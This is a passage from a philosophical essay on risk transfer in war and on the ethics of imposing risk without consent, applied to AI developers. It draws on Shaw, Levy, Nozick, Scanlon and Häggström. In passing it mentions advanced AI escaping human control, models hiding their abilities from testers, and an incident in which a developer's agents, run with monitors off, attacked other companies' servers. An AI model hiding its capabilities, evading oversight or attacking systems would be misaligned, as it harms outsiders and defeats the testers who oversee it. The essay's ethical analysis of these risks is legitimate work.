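Shaw argues that since the Vietnam War, deaths shown on television have been the main political risk of going to war, so a government that loses few soldiers takes much less political risk by fighting. Kaempf's *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* describes how the United States rebuilt its armed forces with this in mind. It moved to an all-volunteer force in 1973, adopted a doctrine in the 1980s based on the view that public support depended on low American casualties, and invested heavily in precision weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, it bombed Iraqi forces for weeks before a four-day ground campaign. Its stock of drones grew from about 200 before September 2001 to more than 7,000 ten years later.

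These decisions limit what a commander can do years later. If he has plenty of aircraft and few infantry within reach, fighting at close quarters may not be practical. A soldier who then calls in an air strike is using the method his government has paid for, and it would be odd to hold him solely responsible for the result.

According to Shaw, most of the transferred risk falls on enemy soldiers, which he counts as an improvement on the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Some falls on local allies who do the fighting on the ground, such as the Kosovo Liberation Army, the Northern Alliance in Afghanistan and Kurdish militias in Iraq, and the rest falls on civilians. Relying on local allies can make a military campaign less effective. Critics blamed reliance on Afghan militias for the failure to catch Osama bin Laden at Tora Bora.

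Shaw uses the phrase "militarism of small massacres" to mean that repeated accidental killings of civilians are a normal part of such wars. Long-range weapons keep soldiers safe, but they sometimes hit the wrong people. Most of these incidents kill a handful of civilians, and some kill between 50 and 100. The worst in the wars he studied, the bombing of a Baghdad shelter in 1991, killed around 400. Armies try to avoid these massacres, but Shaw describes them as "programmed into the risk analysis of war" because planners choose this method knowing that a long bombing campaign will include some.

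Shaw concedes that each killing may pass the usual tests. Nobody aimed at the civilians, the weapons were more accurate than in earlier wars, and a few deaths may not look excessive beside an important military target. He objects to the policy that makes the accidents predictable. Walzer accepted a limit to the risks soldiers must take. Shaw thinks this made rough sense when soldiers were in serious danger, but that it cannot excuse governments that have removed nearly all the danger to their own side. On the estimates he uses, American bombs killed more than 1,000 civilians in the first three months of the war in Afghanistan, while the enemy killed one American official.

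Shaw also claims that Western governments protect civilians only enough to avoid bad publicity. His evidence for this claim about motives is thin. He cites the British politician Robin Cook, who suggested that the Afghan war would be acceptable because it would kill fewer civilians than the attacks of 11 September.

Shaw's estimates for four wars show the pattern he describes. The last column gives the number of civilians killed directly for each Western soldier killed.

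| War | Western soldiers killed by the enemy | Enemy soldiers killed | Civilians killed directly by Western forces | Civilians per Western soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 250 | 20,000 to 56,000 | 3,500 | 14 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | none, as no soldiers died |
| Afghanistan, 2001–03 | 60 | thousands or tens of thousands | 1,000 to 10,000 | 17 to 167 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | 9,200 | 3,750 to 9,900 | 27 to 71 |

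Counting indirect deaths could greatly raise the death toll. Shaw gives a range of 60,000 to 111,000 indirect deaths for the Gulf War, mostly people who fell ill after the bombing destroyed infrastructure. In *The Legitimacy of War Today*, published by E-International Relations, he argues that such deaths do less political harm to governments because governments are less directly responsible for them.

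The figures in the last column show who died. They cannot show how many civilians would have died if the same army had fought at closer range, and a ground invasion also kills civilians. The figures are therefore not Luban's risk transfer ratio, which compares the likely results of two tactics.

### Kosovo, 1999

Kosovo is the standard example because the risk to one side was so low. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in response to its government's campaign against ethnic Albanians in the province. Yugoslav forces killed no NATO soldiers. A review committee set up at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) reported that NATO aircraft flew 38,400 missions and released 23,614 bombs and missiles. For part of the campaign, the aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) to avoid Yugoslav air defences.

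Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign* gives the most careful count of the dead. Human Rights Watch confirmed 90 incidents in which between 488 and 527 civilians died, visited 42 of the sites, and had the names of all the victims in 69 of the incidents. It acknowledged that it might have missed some. The committee also arrived at about 500, but its figure is not independent confirmation because it relied on this count and on a Yugoslav government publication that documented about 495 deaths.

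Other estimates were much higher. Yugoslav officials gave figures from 1,200 to 5,700 dead, although the head of the national statistics office said the highest figures covered a longer period and included other causes of death. An American general put the number at "less than 1,500". Senior American officials acknowledged only 20 to 30 incidents of unintended damage in the whole war.

It is harder to say how many of these people died because the pilots flew high. The best evidence comes from an attack on vehicles near Djakovica on 14 April, which killed about 70 to 75 people. NATO said the vehicles looked military to the naked eye from the aircraft, although they looked like tractors on the cockpit video. The committee thought the crews could have benefited from viewing the target from lower down early on. But it also believed modern technology had let pilots distinguish military targets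 from civilian ones in the vast majority of cases. Human Rights Watch raised the same worry about height and concluded there was not enough evidence to settle it.

Other deaths resulted from choices that did little or nothing to protect pilots. Cluster bombs, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, killed between 90 and 150 civilians. NATO also attacked a bridge in Varvarin at midday, and Human Rights Watch found no evidence that the timing mattered for destroying it. Afterwards NATO told pilots not to attack bridges in daylight, at weekends, on market days or on holidays. It had already told them not to attack military vehicles mixed with civilian ones, and the White House had stopped American use of cluster bombs. None of these changes required pilots to fly lower. When Human Rights Watch (2000) announced its findings, its director, Kenneth Roth, said NATO "should have done more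 to protect civilians". This seems right, but some of the precautions NATO failed to take were easy, and neglecting those is carelessness more than risk transfer.

The committee recommended no criminal investigation. It saw nothing inherently unlawful in flying above the reach of air defences, and it listed as unresolved the question of how far a commander must expose his own forces to spare civilians. It also considered the problem that troubles Shaw. In an earlier judgment, the same tribunal had suggested that many attacks of doubtful legality might together break the law, even if no single one clearly did. The committee answered that attacks which are each lawful do not together amount to a crime. That may be sound criminal law, but it does not settle whether the policy behind the attacks was just.

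The ICTY committee's review was limited because it worked only from documents and did not travel to Yugoslavia. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Says NATO Didn’t Commit War Crimes* reports that in 2000 the chief prosecutor, Carla del Ponte, accepted the committee's conclusion and told the UN Security Council that NATO had made "some mistakes" but had not deliberately targeted civilians. Human Rights Watch found no evidence of war crimes but concluded that NATO had violated the laws of war, partly by taking too little care to identify civilians when it attacked convoys.

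### Levy's death hierarchies

In *Whose Life Is Worth More?*, the Israeli political sociologist Yagil Levy tries to measure risk transfer more rigorously. He argues that every state at war has a *death hierarchy*, a ranking of how much it values the lives of its own soldiers, its own civilians and enemy noncombatants. He wants to explain these rankings and does not discuss what they should be.

In Levy's account, the ranking depends on how willing the public is to lose soldiers and to see force used. If the public will accept neither, the government may avoid military action and leave its own civilians in danger. If the public will not accept the loss of soldiers but can be persuaded to accept more force, the government shifts risk to enemy noncombatants. Levy calls the shift *strategic* when leaders send no ground troops, as in Kosovo, and *tactical* when they send troops but protect them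 with heavy fire from artillery and aircraft.

A hierarchy can change during a single campaign. American-led forces attacked the Iraqi city of Fallujah in April 2004 and stopped after three weeks, largely because of criticism over civilian deaths. They returned in November with strict rules against firing on noncombatants except in self-defence, yet more Iraqi civilians died than in the first attack. Israel began its 2014 campaign in Gaza more cautiously than its campaign of 2008 and 2009, and again more civilians died. In both cases the rules loosened as the fighting went on, so an army's written rules are weak evidence of how it distributes risk.

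Death ratios alone are not much better evidence. Levy doubts that Shaw can compare ratios from wars with different goals and terrain, and prefers to compare campaigns in the same place. Even there, the number of civilians killed for each soldier lost can change because the mission or the enemy has changed. He therefore combines three or four ratios comparing deaths among a state's own soldiers and civilians with deaths among enemy fighters and civilians, and checks whether they match what the army did on the ground.

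The number of civilians killed per soldier lost can rise even when an army has not shifted risk onto civilians. Suppose an army loses 10 soldiers and kills 100 civilians and 100 enemy fighters in its first campaign. In the next, it loses 5 soldiers and kills 100 civilians and 200 fighters. The number of civilians killed per soldier lost has doubled, from 10 to 20, which looks like risk transfer. But the number of civilians killed per enemy fighter killed has halved, from 1 to 0.5, so the army may have become better at finding enemy fighters. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how the army's tactics changed.

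### Smith's objection

In *Two Dogmas of the New War Thesis*, Smith (2018) disputes two widespread beliefs about modern war. The first is that civilians have made up a growing share of casualties since the early twentieth century. Smith replies that nobody yet has data reliable enough to establish trends in civilian casualties. The second is that governments have become more willing to risk the lives of noncombatants than those of their own soldiers. He replies that there are many older examples of such risk transfer.

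Shaw's table supports the complaint about data. His upper estimate of civilian deaths in Afghanistan is ten times his lower one. Western governments publish the names of their dead soldiers but produce no figures for the civilians they kill. The figures for military deaths are also less certain than they look. Shaw counts about 140 Western soldiers killed by the enemy in Iraq in 2003, whereas Kaempf describes only 31 of the 139 American deaths during the invasion as combat-related. Using Kaempf's figure would make the ratio of civilian to military deaths several times higher.

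The historical point is also a good one, but not every example supports it. Kaempf mentions the Battle of Omdurman in 1898, in which British-led forces with machine guns killed about 11,000 Sudanese and lost 48. The Sudanese dead were fighters, so the battle does not show an army passing risk to civilians. Aerial bombing is a closer parallel, and Shaw himself says that the new way of war is a reinvention of British and American reliance on air power since the 1920s.

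Smith's objections are therefore strong against the claim that risk transfer has increased, but much weaker against the claim that it happens. If earlier armies also did this, that is more evidence that armies transfer risk. The casualty count for Kosovo is also far better than most casualty data, and the records of how NATO fought there do not depend on casualty figures. Whether risk transfer is wrong does not depend on whether it has increased.

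### How safe may a state make itself at others' expense?

Transferring risk is not always wrong, because people in serious danger may sometimes endanger others to protect themselves. In *Unsatisfying Wars*, Blum and Luban (2014) ask when a state has become safe enough that it must stop fighting. Under their principle of *Just Management of Military Risk*, a state that has reduced its own risk to a *morally legitimate bearable* level may not reduce it further by shifting risk onto innocent outsiders.

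They consider two simpler limits and reject both. One is the risk a country faced before the war. President Obama suggested something like this in 2013, when he compared the threat from al-Qaeda with the attacks of the 1980s and 1990s. But a risk isn't fair just because a country used to face it. The other limit is whatever risk people find bearable. But people in the Democratic Republic of Congo may have grown used to dangers nobody should have to live with, and the Swiss may expect a degree of safety they could keep only at other people's expense.

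Blum and Luban instead ask us to imagine choosing a limit without knowing which country we will live in. They say we should ask which dangers would make everyday life unbearable, remembering that an unbearable danger can justify harming others. They do not carry out this thought experiment, but they expect it to yield a range rather than a single number. The principle therefore rules out fighting to eliminate all risk, but it gives little guidance in closer cases.

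They also give two versions of the principle, which are not equivalent. In the stricter version, a state that is safe enough may not shift any more risk to innocent outsiders. In the looser version, a state may not get its own risk below the bearable level by pushing outsiders above that level or making things worse for those already above it. The looser version would let a very safe state pass small risks to outsiders who are also very safe.

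Blum and Luban's main example is Afghanistan. They assume for the sake of argument that the United States was right to invade in 2001. When they wrote, the threat from al-Qaeda in the region had fallen greatly, but the war was still killing about 200 Afghan civilians a month and wounding 350. The American-led coalition did not inflict many of these casualties itself, but the conflict caused them. They conclude that the war had arguably gone on too long, because Afghans were suffering great harm for small gains in American safety.

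Blum and Luban add a check called *Minimum Consistency Toward Risks*, which compares the risk a state wants to reduce by force with other risks of similar size that its people tolerate. They cite an estimate that an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack is 1 in 3.5 million, against 1 in 8,000 for homicide and 1 in 500 for cancer. The homicide figure looks too high, since they also report about 15,000 killings a year, which is closer to 1 in 20,000. Either way, terrorism is by far the smallest of the three risks. If a country still spends far more effort on terrorism, one possible reason is that foreigners bear much of the burden of a war on terrorists, while its own citizens bear the burden of fighting crime or disease.

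The check also applies to how a government presents a risk. If the years are independent, a 10% chance of attack each year means about an 80% chance of at least one attack over fifteen years. A government that uses the larger figure to argue for war should also assess other dangers over fifteen years.

Blum and Luban offer this as a rule of thumb, not a moral duty. It would be strange if what a state owes foreigners depended on how much its citizens worry about food safety. People can also have good reasons to treat equal risks differently. For instance, they accept much greater risks when they choose them, and protecting citizens from violence is one of the basic purposes of a state. A government could also pass the test by neglecting every danger equally. A large inconsistency is best treated as a reason to demand a better justification.

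They would also require a state to invest in its own defences, such as shelters and warning systems, before it uses force. The investment would show that the state is willing to bear part of the cost of its own safety.

### Signs of risk transfer in any organisation

Outsiders often cannot see which safer options an organisation rejected, but several features of these wars would be warning signs elsewhere too:

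- The organisation settles how much protection outsiders get through its budgets, equipment and standing rules, before anyone has to deal with a particular case.
- Its planners can predict that accidents will happen, but it treats each one as an isolated mistake.
- It keeps careful records of harm to its own people and poor records of harm to outsiders.
- It adopts precautions after public criticism that it could have taken from the start.
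- It insists on very low risk for itself when outsiders bear the cost, but tolerates larger risks when it would have to pay to reduce them.

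## When is it wrong to impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it?

A duty to spare outsiders need not depend on anything special about war. People put strangers at risk whenever they drive a car or fly a plane, and they rarely ask first. A theory of when this is wrong has to avoid two absurd results. If everyone had a right never to face any risk from anyone else, nobody could permissibly drive through an inhabited town. Philosophers call this the *problem of paralysis*. But if people had a right against harm and not against risk, someone could play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger without wronging her, as long as the gun didn't fire.

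Most people accept some risks imposed without consent, but not all. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, observes that most people think it wrong to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in 1 billion. According to Waisman's *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual*, negligence law likewise rests on the idea that people may build skyscrapers or run power plants, which can kill bystanders, as long as they take reasonable precautions. This is already a duty to pay for safety, but Waisman adds that there is no consensus about what a reasonable precaution is.

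### Adding up the expected harm

Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, usually deal with risk by multiplying. The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

*expected value = (probability of outcome 1 × its value) + (probability of outcome 2 × its value) + …*

Careful driving passes this test because it is useful and seldom kills anyone, while Russian roulette fails because nobody gains much from it. A utilitarian could instead judge an action by what actually happens, but Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why few people would accept this. Suppose a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load unless engineers reinforce it. They don't reinforce it, and the load gets across safely. If only the result counted, they would have made the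 right decision. By the same reasoning, releasing an AI model could never be reckless if nothing went wrong.

Expected value gives developers a reason to pay to reduce a risk, but it leaves out the idea that they owe something in particular to the people they themselves endanger. Suppose a developer can run tests that would lower the chance of a $500 million loss to outsiders from 1% to 0.5%. The tests would prevent $2.5 million of expected loss, so by this argument the developer should run them if they cost $1 million but not if they cost $3 million. Describing the developer as imposing a risk rather than failing to reduce one doesn't change this result, because the totals are the same. By the same reasoning, the developer would have more reason to spend the money on protecting people from earthquakes if that did more good.

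Counting expected deaths also ignores how a risk is spread. Hansson compares giving one person a 90% chance of death with giving each of a hundred people a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a utilitarian who counts deaths equally must choose to put all the danger on one person. Such a utilitarian also can't be especially cautious about large disasters. They must prefer a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die to a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, because the expected number of deaths is half as large. Many people would want a company to worry more about the larger disaster than this calculation allows.

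### Rights and compensation

The American philosopher Robert Nozick tried to give individuals firmer protection. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he pictures each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. He then asks why we should not allow anyone to cross it as long as they pay full compensation.

One of his answers is fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour was lucky. But if a man tells her that he may break her arm next month and will pay her $2,000 if he does, she will spend the month in dread. Everyone else who hears that people may injure others if they pay for it will be afraid too, and nobody will compensate them for that fear. Another answer is that compensation that only covers the victim's loss is unfair to her, because if the injurer had needed her permission, she could have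 bargained for a share of his gain. Also, no payment can make up for some injuries, and others cost more than the injurer can pay.

Risk is harder for Nozick's theory of rights to handle, because a risky act may never cross anyone's boundary. He asks how small the probability of a rights violation must be before imposing that risk no longer violates rights. People who believe in natural rights have no minimum amount of harm from which to derive the obvious answer, a threshold of expected harm, because they think that stealing even a penny violates those rights. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that the difficulty "seems fatal" to a right not to be put at risk unless somebody can explain which level of risk matters morally and why.

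Nozick therefore considers three policies towards a risky act:

1. Forbid it, even if it turns out to hurt nobody.
2. Allow it if the person responsible compensates everyone who is actually hurt.
3. Allow it if the person responsible compensates everyone who faces the risk, hurt or not.

He thinks that paying everyone at risk is the fairest policy in principle, especially where the danger is death, since nobody can compensate the dead. But it would be extremely cumbersome. After the July break-in, OpenAI would have had to pay every company whose servers its agents might have attacked, including those that never noticed anything. Paying only the victims is much easier, but it lets a developer choose whichever is cheaper, taking precautions or paying compensation. Under this policy, the developer has a duty to make good the harm, but no separate duty to reduce the risk unless compensation would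 not work. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* defends a limit of this kind, arguing that it is wrong to impose a risk of more harm than anyone could realistically repair.

Nozick's chapter also bears on who should pay for safety. He worries that banning a risky activity can be unfair to the person it restricts. A driver with epilepsy may never hurt anyone, yet a driving ban would seriously disadvantage him in a society that depends on cars. Nozick suggests that the people the ban makes safer should compensate him. But he denies that people living near a factory owe its owner the profits he loses when he is barred from using an efficient but very risky process. An AI developer that gives up a lucrative but dangerous feature seems much closer to the factory owner than to the driver. If so, outsiders do not have to compensate the developer for taking a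 precaution, even if they would gain more from it than the developer would lose.

### Risks that people impose on each other

When two people drive on the same road, each endangers the other about equally. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, based a theory of legal liability on whether risks are mutual in this way. He argued that a victim has a right to compensation for harm from a *nonreciprocal* risk, one greater in degree and different in kind from those the victim imposes in return, unless the person who created it has an excuse. For example, a pilot whose plane crashes into a house must pay, because householders pose no danger to planes overhead. If the plane hits another plane, both pilots were creating similar risks, so a pilot owes the other compensation only if he flew carelessly.

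Fletcher contrasts this with the view that victims must bear the loss from any risk whose benefits to society exceed its costs. A 1910 Minnesota case shows the difference. A captain kept a ship tied to another man's dock during a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The captain was right to stay, because going to sea would have been foolhardy. The court still ordered the shipowner to pay, because he had saved his ship at the dock owner's expense. Similarly, even if a developer is right to make the common defence that releasing a risky technology does more good than harm, it does not follow that the people harmed should bear the loss.

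Most outsiders don't impose risks on an AI developer like those it imposes on them. A hospital, for example, can't accidentally hack into OpenAI. Two developers that both test hacking agents might be more like two pilots who endanger each other, but Hugging Face was closer to the householder on the ground.

Fletcher's theory is weaker as a reason for taking precautions, because it concerns who should pay after an accident. He applies it to activities that a court would not stop, such as building a reservoir that later floods a neighbour's mine. A developer could comply with it by releasing a dangerous model and compensating everyone the model hurts. Reciprocity also can't be the only test of whether a risk is fair. An ambulance endangers pedestrians more than they endanger it, but they have good reason to want ambulances on the road.

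Hansson starts from a right not to face risks from other people's actions, and then asks when something else overrides it. Part of his answer is that people can exchange risks and benefits of different kinds. He thinks exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits her. The developer must then show that an outsider gets a fair exchange, which may depend on whether she benefits from AI in other ways. The developer also has a reason to pay for precautions before any accident, since lowering her risk is the most direct way to make the exchange fairer. But Hansson does not say how much she must benefit, and a company could easily persuade itself that its product helps everybody.

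### What each person could object to

*Contractualism*, as the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed it, is the view that an action is right if it follows from principles that no individual could reasonably reject. To apply it, we compare the strongest objection any one person has to each option, without adding up different people's objections. On this view, if we can either save one woman's life or spare any number of people a mild headache, we should save her.

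It is less clear what a person may object to when nobody knows who will be hurt. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates the dispute with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another has a 0.1% chance of failing for each child, so about 1,000 children will die, but it leaves the rest completely healthy.

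Frick judges the options by each child's prospects beforehand, which philosophers call the *ex ante* view. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The vaccine that paralyses gives each child a value of 8, and the risky one gives an expected value of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Anyone who cared only about a particular child would choose the risky vaccine for her, and this is true of every child. On the *ex post* view, we look instead at how badly the worst-off person will fare in the end. Some children are practically certain to die if we choose the risky vaccine, and death is much worse than a paralysed leg, so we should choose the one that paralyses. Scanlon took the *ex post* view but changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

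Rüger thinks that was a mistake. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at the one box with weak glass, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will suffer cuts that reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has, as far as you know, a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box, and each hostage's life has a slightly higher expected value if the villain shoots at that box (9.62 against 9.52). The *ex ante* view then allows you to let the person inside die. Rüger can't see why hiding the hostages should make such a difference, and it is hard to disagree with him. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a compromise that counts objective risk instead of risk based on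 what people know. This would presumably protect the hostage in the weak box, who will certainly die if the villain shoots at it, but Rüger doubts that objective probabilities of this sort exist.

The dispute matters greatly for AI developers, because the risks they impose are often tiny for each person but spread over very many people. Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend a month on security tests. If it releases now, each of 20 million outsiders has a one in a million chance of losing $1 million in an attack that the tests would have prevented. If it waits, each of its 10,000 investors loses $1,000.

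| What we compare | If the developer releases now | If it waits | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected loss | $20 million | $10 million | Wait |
| Largest loss to one person, judged beforehand | $1 | $1,000 | Release |
| Largest loss to one person, judged afterwards | $1 million | $1,000 | Wait |

With 5 million outsiders instead of 20 million, the total expected loss from releasing now falls to $5 million, and a utilitarian would no longer wait. Neither contractualist answer changes, because neither depends on adding up different people's losses. The chance that somebody would lose $1 million is still more than 99%.

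The *ex ante* view seems to have implausible results. An investor's $1,000 outweighs an outsider's $1 no matter how many outsiders there are. If the same $10 million cost fell on 20 million small shareholders, each would lose 50 cents and the developer would have to wait. It is strange that a company should owe outsiders more care just because it has more shareholders. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* also points out that the *ex ante* view can't explain why the people who are eventually hurt should receive compensation. The *ex post* view avoids these results, but it comes close to forbidding ordinary activities such as driving, because some pedestrian will die if we allow driving and her objection is stronger than any motorist's objection to a ban.

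Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, considers a different test that gives weight to the aims an action is consistent with, whatever the person intends. This resembles Walzer's demand that soldiers show by their conduct that they mean to spare civilians. A careful driver acts like someone who wants to get to work without hurting anybody. A developer that skips a cheap safeguard does not act like someone who wants outsiders to be safe, even if its managers hope nothing goes wrong. This seems a better basis for a duty to pay than either way of comparing objections, because it applies before any accident and does not require a developer to avoid all risk. However, a developer cannot use it to decide when a safeguard is too expensive.

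### Häggström's taxi

These theories are about risk in general. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) applies similar ideas to the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control and kills everyone. He concludes that leading AI companies are acting impermissibly.

Häggström begins with a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had an even stronger duty of restraint when deciding whether to release GPT-5. Nobody could reliably estimate the probability of catastrophe, the stakes were vastly greater, and Altman, unlike the taxi driver, had not asked the people he was putting at risk.

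The lack of consent and of reliable estimates are good reasons for restraint, but the size of the stakes is a weaker reason than it looks. If a model had a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person on Earth would face the same danger as each passenger in the taxi. The benefits would also be spread over billions of people, and Häggström accepts that they would be worth far more than five minutes in a taxi. Multiplying both the risk and the benefits by two billion does not make the bargain worse, unless human extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Many people believe it is, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Häggström has some sympathy with this idea but sees no need to argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone by 2030.

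He then asks what probability of extinction would be acceptable. It can't be zero, since even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. But with eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

The American computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed calling the highest risk a person would accept their *Faust parameter*, and by Häggström's account he put his own at 2%. He reasoned that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from some of them. Aaronson has also given 2% as his estimate of the danger. In *On being wrong about AI*, he explained that he took the geometric mean of the roughly 50% his most worried friends would think sane and the roughly 0.1% his other friends might accept, so that "both camps would sneer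 at me equally". The risk someone expects is different from the risk he would tolerate, so this joking explanation of his estimate does not show that a 2% risk is acceptable. In a later post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as its authors and should update his views.

Häggström does not state his own Faust parameter, but he thinks current risk levels, which he puts in double-digit percentages, are far above it. He recognises that others will dispute this estimate and says the companies must show that the risk is small before they release a model. He thinks their tests cannot show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, a capable model may hide its abilities from the testers, and the testers are themselves exposed to the model while they work.

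If Häggström is right, a developer can spend heavily on safety and still act wrongly. A company that lowered the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% would prevent 400 million expected deaths, and a utilitarian would give it credit for that. But it would still be imposing a risk that almost nobody thinks is permissible. Spending to reduce a risk makes a release permissible only if the remaining risk is acceptable, and sometimes a developer can get the risk that low only by abandoning the release.

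### How small risks add up

Someone who thinks a 2% chance of extinction is acceptable for one model will presumably think the same of the next. Häggström warns that after a few dozen releases at this level, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release carries the same independent probability *p* of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

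At 2% a release, the total is 49.7% after 34 releases and 50.7% after 35.

| Risk per release | After 10 releases | After 35 releases | After 100 releases | Releases needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% | 35 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3.4% | 9.5% | 693 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.0035% | 0.01% | 693,147 |

Aaronson's 2% figure, as Häggström reports it, concerns continued AI development as a whole, so it is fairer to apply it to the total risk over 35 releases than to each release. Each one could then carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

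The formula assumes that the releases are independent, which they probably are not. If there were a 2% chance that the usual training methods produce dangerous models, and no danger otherwise, the total risk would stay at 2% however many models companies released. Developers might also learn something from each safe release. But later models are more capable, so their individual risks may grow. Häggström's "few dozen" is best read as a warning about approving each release separately, not as a forecast.

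The risk also accumulates across companies, which makes it hard to say who should pay to reduce it. Nozick noticed that a hundred people may each do something too safe to worry anyone and together create a serious danger. Forbidding all hundred acts would be excessive, but somebody has to decide which ones are valuable enough to allow, and no individual is entitled to decide that for the rest. As of April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still listed as unsolved the problem of how AI developers could measure the risk that builds up across the whole industry, when some of them consider only *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what would exist anyway. If every developer adds only a little to what its rivals have already done, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total keeps rising.

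### Consent, tiny probabilities and the cost of waiting

Much of the complaint against AI companies is that nobody agreed to these risks, but requiring every person's agreement would let any one person stop any project that affected everybody. Hansson describes the result as "a society of stalemates", in which each resident could forbid the others to drive. Häggström accepts that medical informed consent does not suit such cases. He asks instead for collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed.

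A vote is a more realistic demand, but it is not really consent. People on the losing side would still face the risk against their will, and so would everyone in countries that held no vote. An election would show that the decision was legitimate, which also matters.

Another substitute for actual consent is to ask what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society, much as Blum and Luban do for the risks of war. The philosopher John Rawls thought that such people, if they also knew nothing about probabilities, would choose the option with the best worst-case outcome. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected utility. People choosing in Rawls's way would probably reject any serious chance of extinction, but those choosing in Harsanyi's way would accept a small one for a large enough benefit. Appealing to hypothetical consent therefore leaves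 the disagreement about how to weigh risks unresolved.

Critics can also question the figure of 8,000 expected deaths, because it multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss. The same method gives absurd results once possible future people are counted. With Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ such people on Earth, a one in a million chance of extinction amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. On some of his larger estimates, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would give trillions, which would rule out everyday acts such as crossing a street. Häggström concedes the point and declines to call a one in a million risk impermissible on this calculation alone. But the objection has little force against someone who thinks the real risk is 10%, and he cites a 2023 estimate of 10% to 25% by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

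Very low risk estimates are also hard to trust. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that the possibility of expert error may be a large part of the risk. Suppose a developer calculates a one in a million chance of catastrophe, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, almost all of it from the possible mistake. Häggström gives the example of three physicists who examined, before the first nuclear test in 1945, whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, and the test went ahead in July, but in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work on the question "highly desirable".

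The remaining reply is that delaying a model can also lead to deaths. If a model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a week, a four-week delay would lead to 4,000 deaths. This would exactly cancel the benefit of halving a one in a million risk of extinction, which would also save an expected 4,000 lives. The reply is much weaker against a 2% risk, because halving it would save an expected 80 million lives, and the delay could last more than 1,500 years before it led to as many deaths.

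A utilitarian would decide by that comparison alone. Someone who believes in rights, or in Fletcher's reciprocity, would add that the patients lose help they might have had, while the people a model harms suffer from a danger the developer created. That makes the patients' claim weaker, though not negligible when lives are at stake. Their claim also counts only against precautions that delay the release. A developer that could make the model equally safe by spending money on better monitoring, without any delay, cannot cite the patients as a reason not to pay.

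## Is an AI developer enough like an army for the comparison to hold?

Only some of the differences between AI developers and armies matter morally. Soldiers have duties to civilians partly because they create danger for other people and choose how to distribute it, and partly because of their role, since the public pays them to face danger on its behalf. A developer may have some of these duties but not all of them.

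### What developers have in common with soldiers

The most important similarity is that armies and AI developers both create the danger. Luban argued that soldiers must take care because the violence that threatens civilians is their own. McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, adds that a soldier who has to choose between his own safety and that of civilians is often choosing between killing and letting someone die. Most people think a woman may save herself instead of two strangers, but not that she may save herself by doing something that kills even one stranger as a side effect. If people may not do this to save their own lives, it is hard to see how a company could do it to save money. The argument is weaker when the company imposes only a small risk, because nearly everyone imposes small risks on others. But the company still has a reason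 to reduce that risk which it doesn't have for dangers it played no part in creating.

An AI developer and an army can also both choose between methods that distribute risk differently. OpenAI could have run its July test with its monitors on, just as an army can fight at close quarters instead of from a distance.

The comparison is more complicated when it comes to ability. Soldiers can protect themselves better than civilians can because they have armour and training, whereas a developer can often protect other people better than those people can protect themselves. For example, Hugging Face could fix the flaws in its own platform, but it could not read OpenAI's logs or switch off OpenAI's agents. Saeri and colleagues note that the people most exposed to AI risks are not always those best placed to reduce them. They call this a form of *moral hazard*, in which one party has too little reason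 to be careful because others bear the consequences. They add that the public similarly depends on engineers and regulators in other fields.

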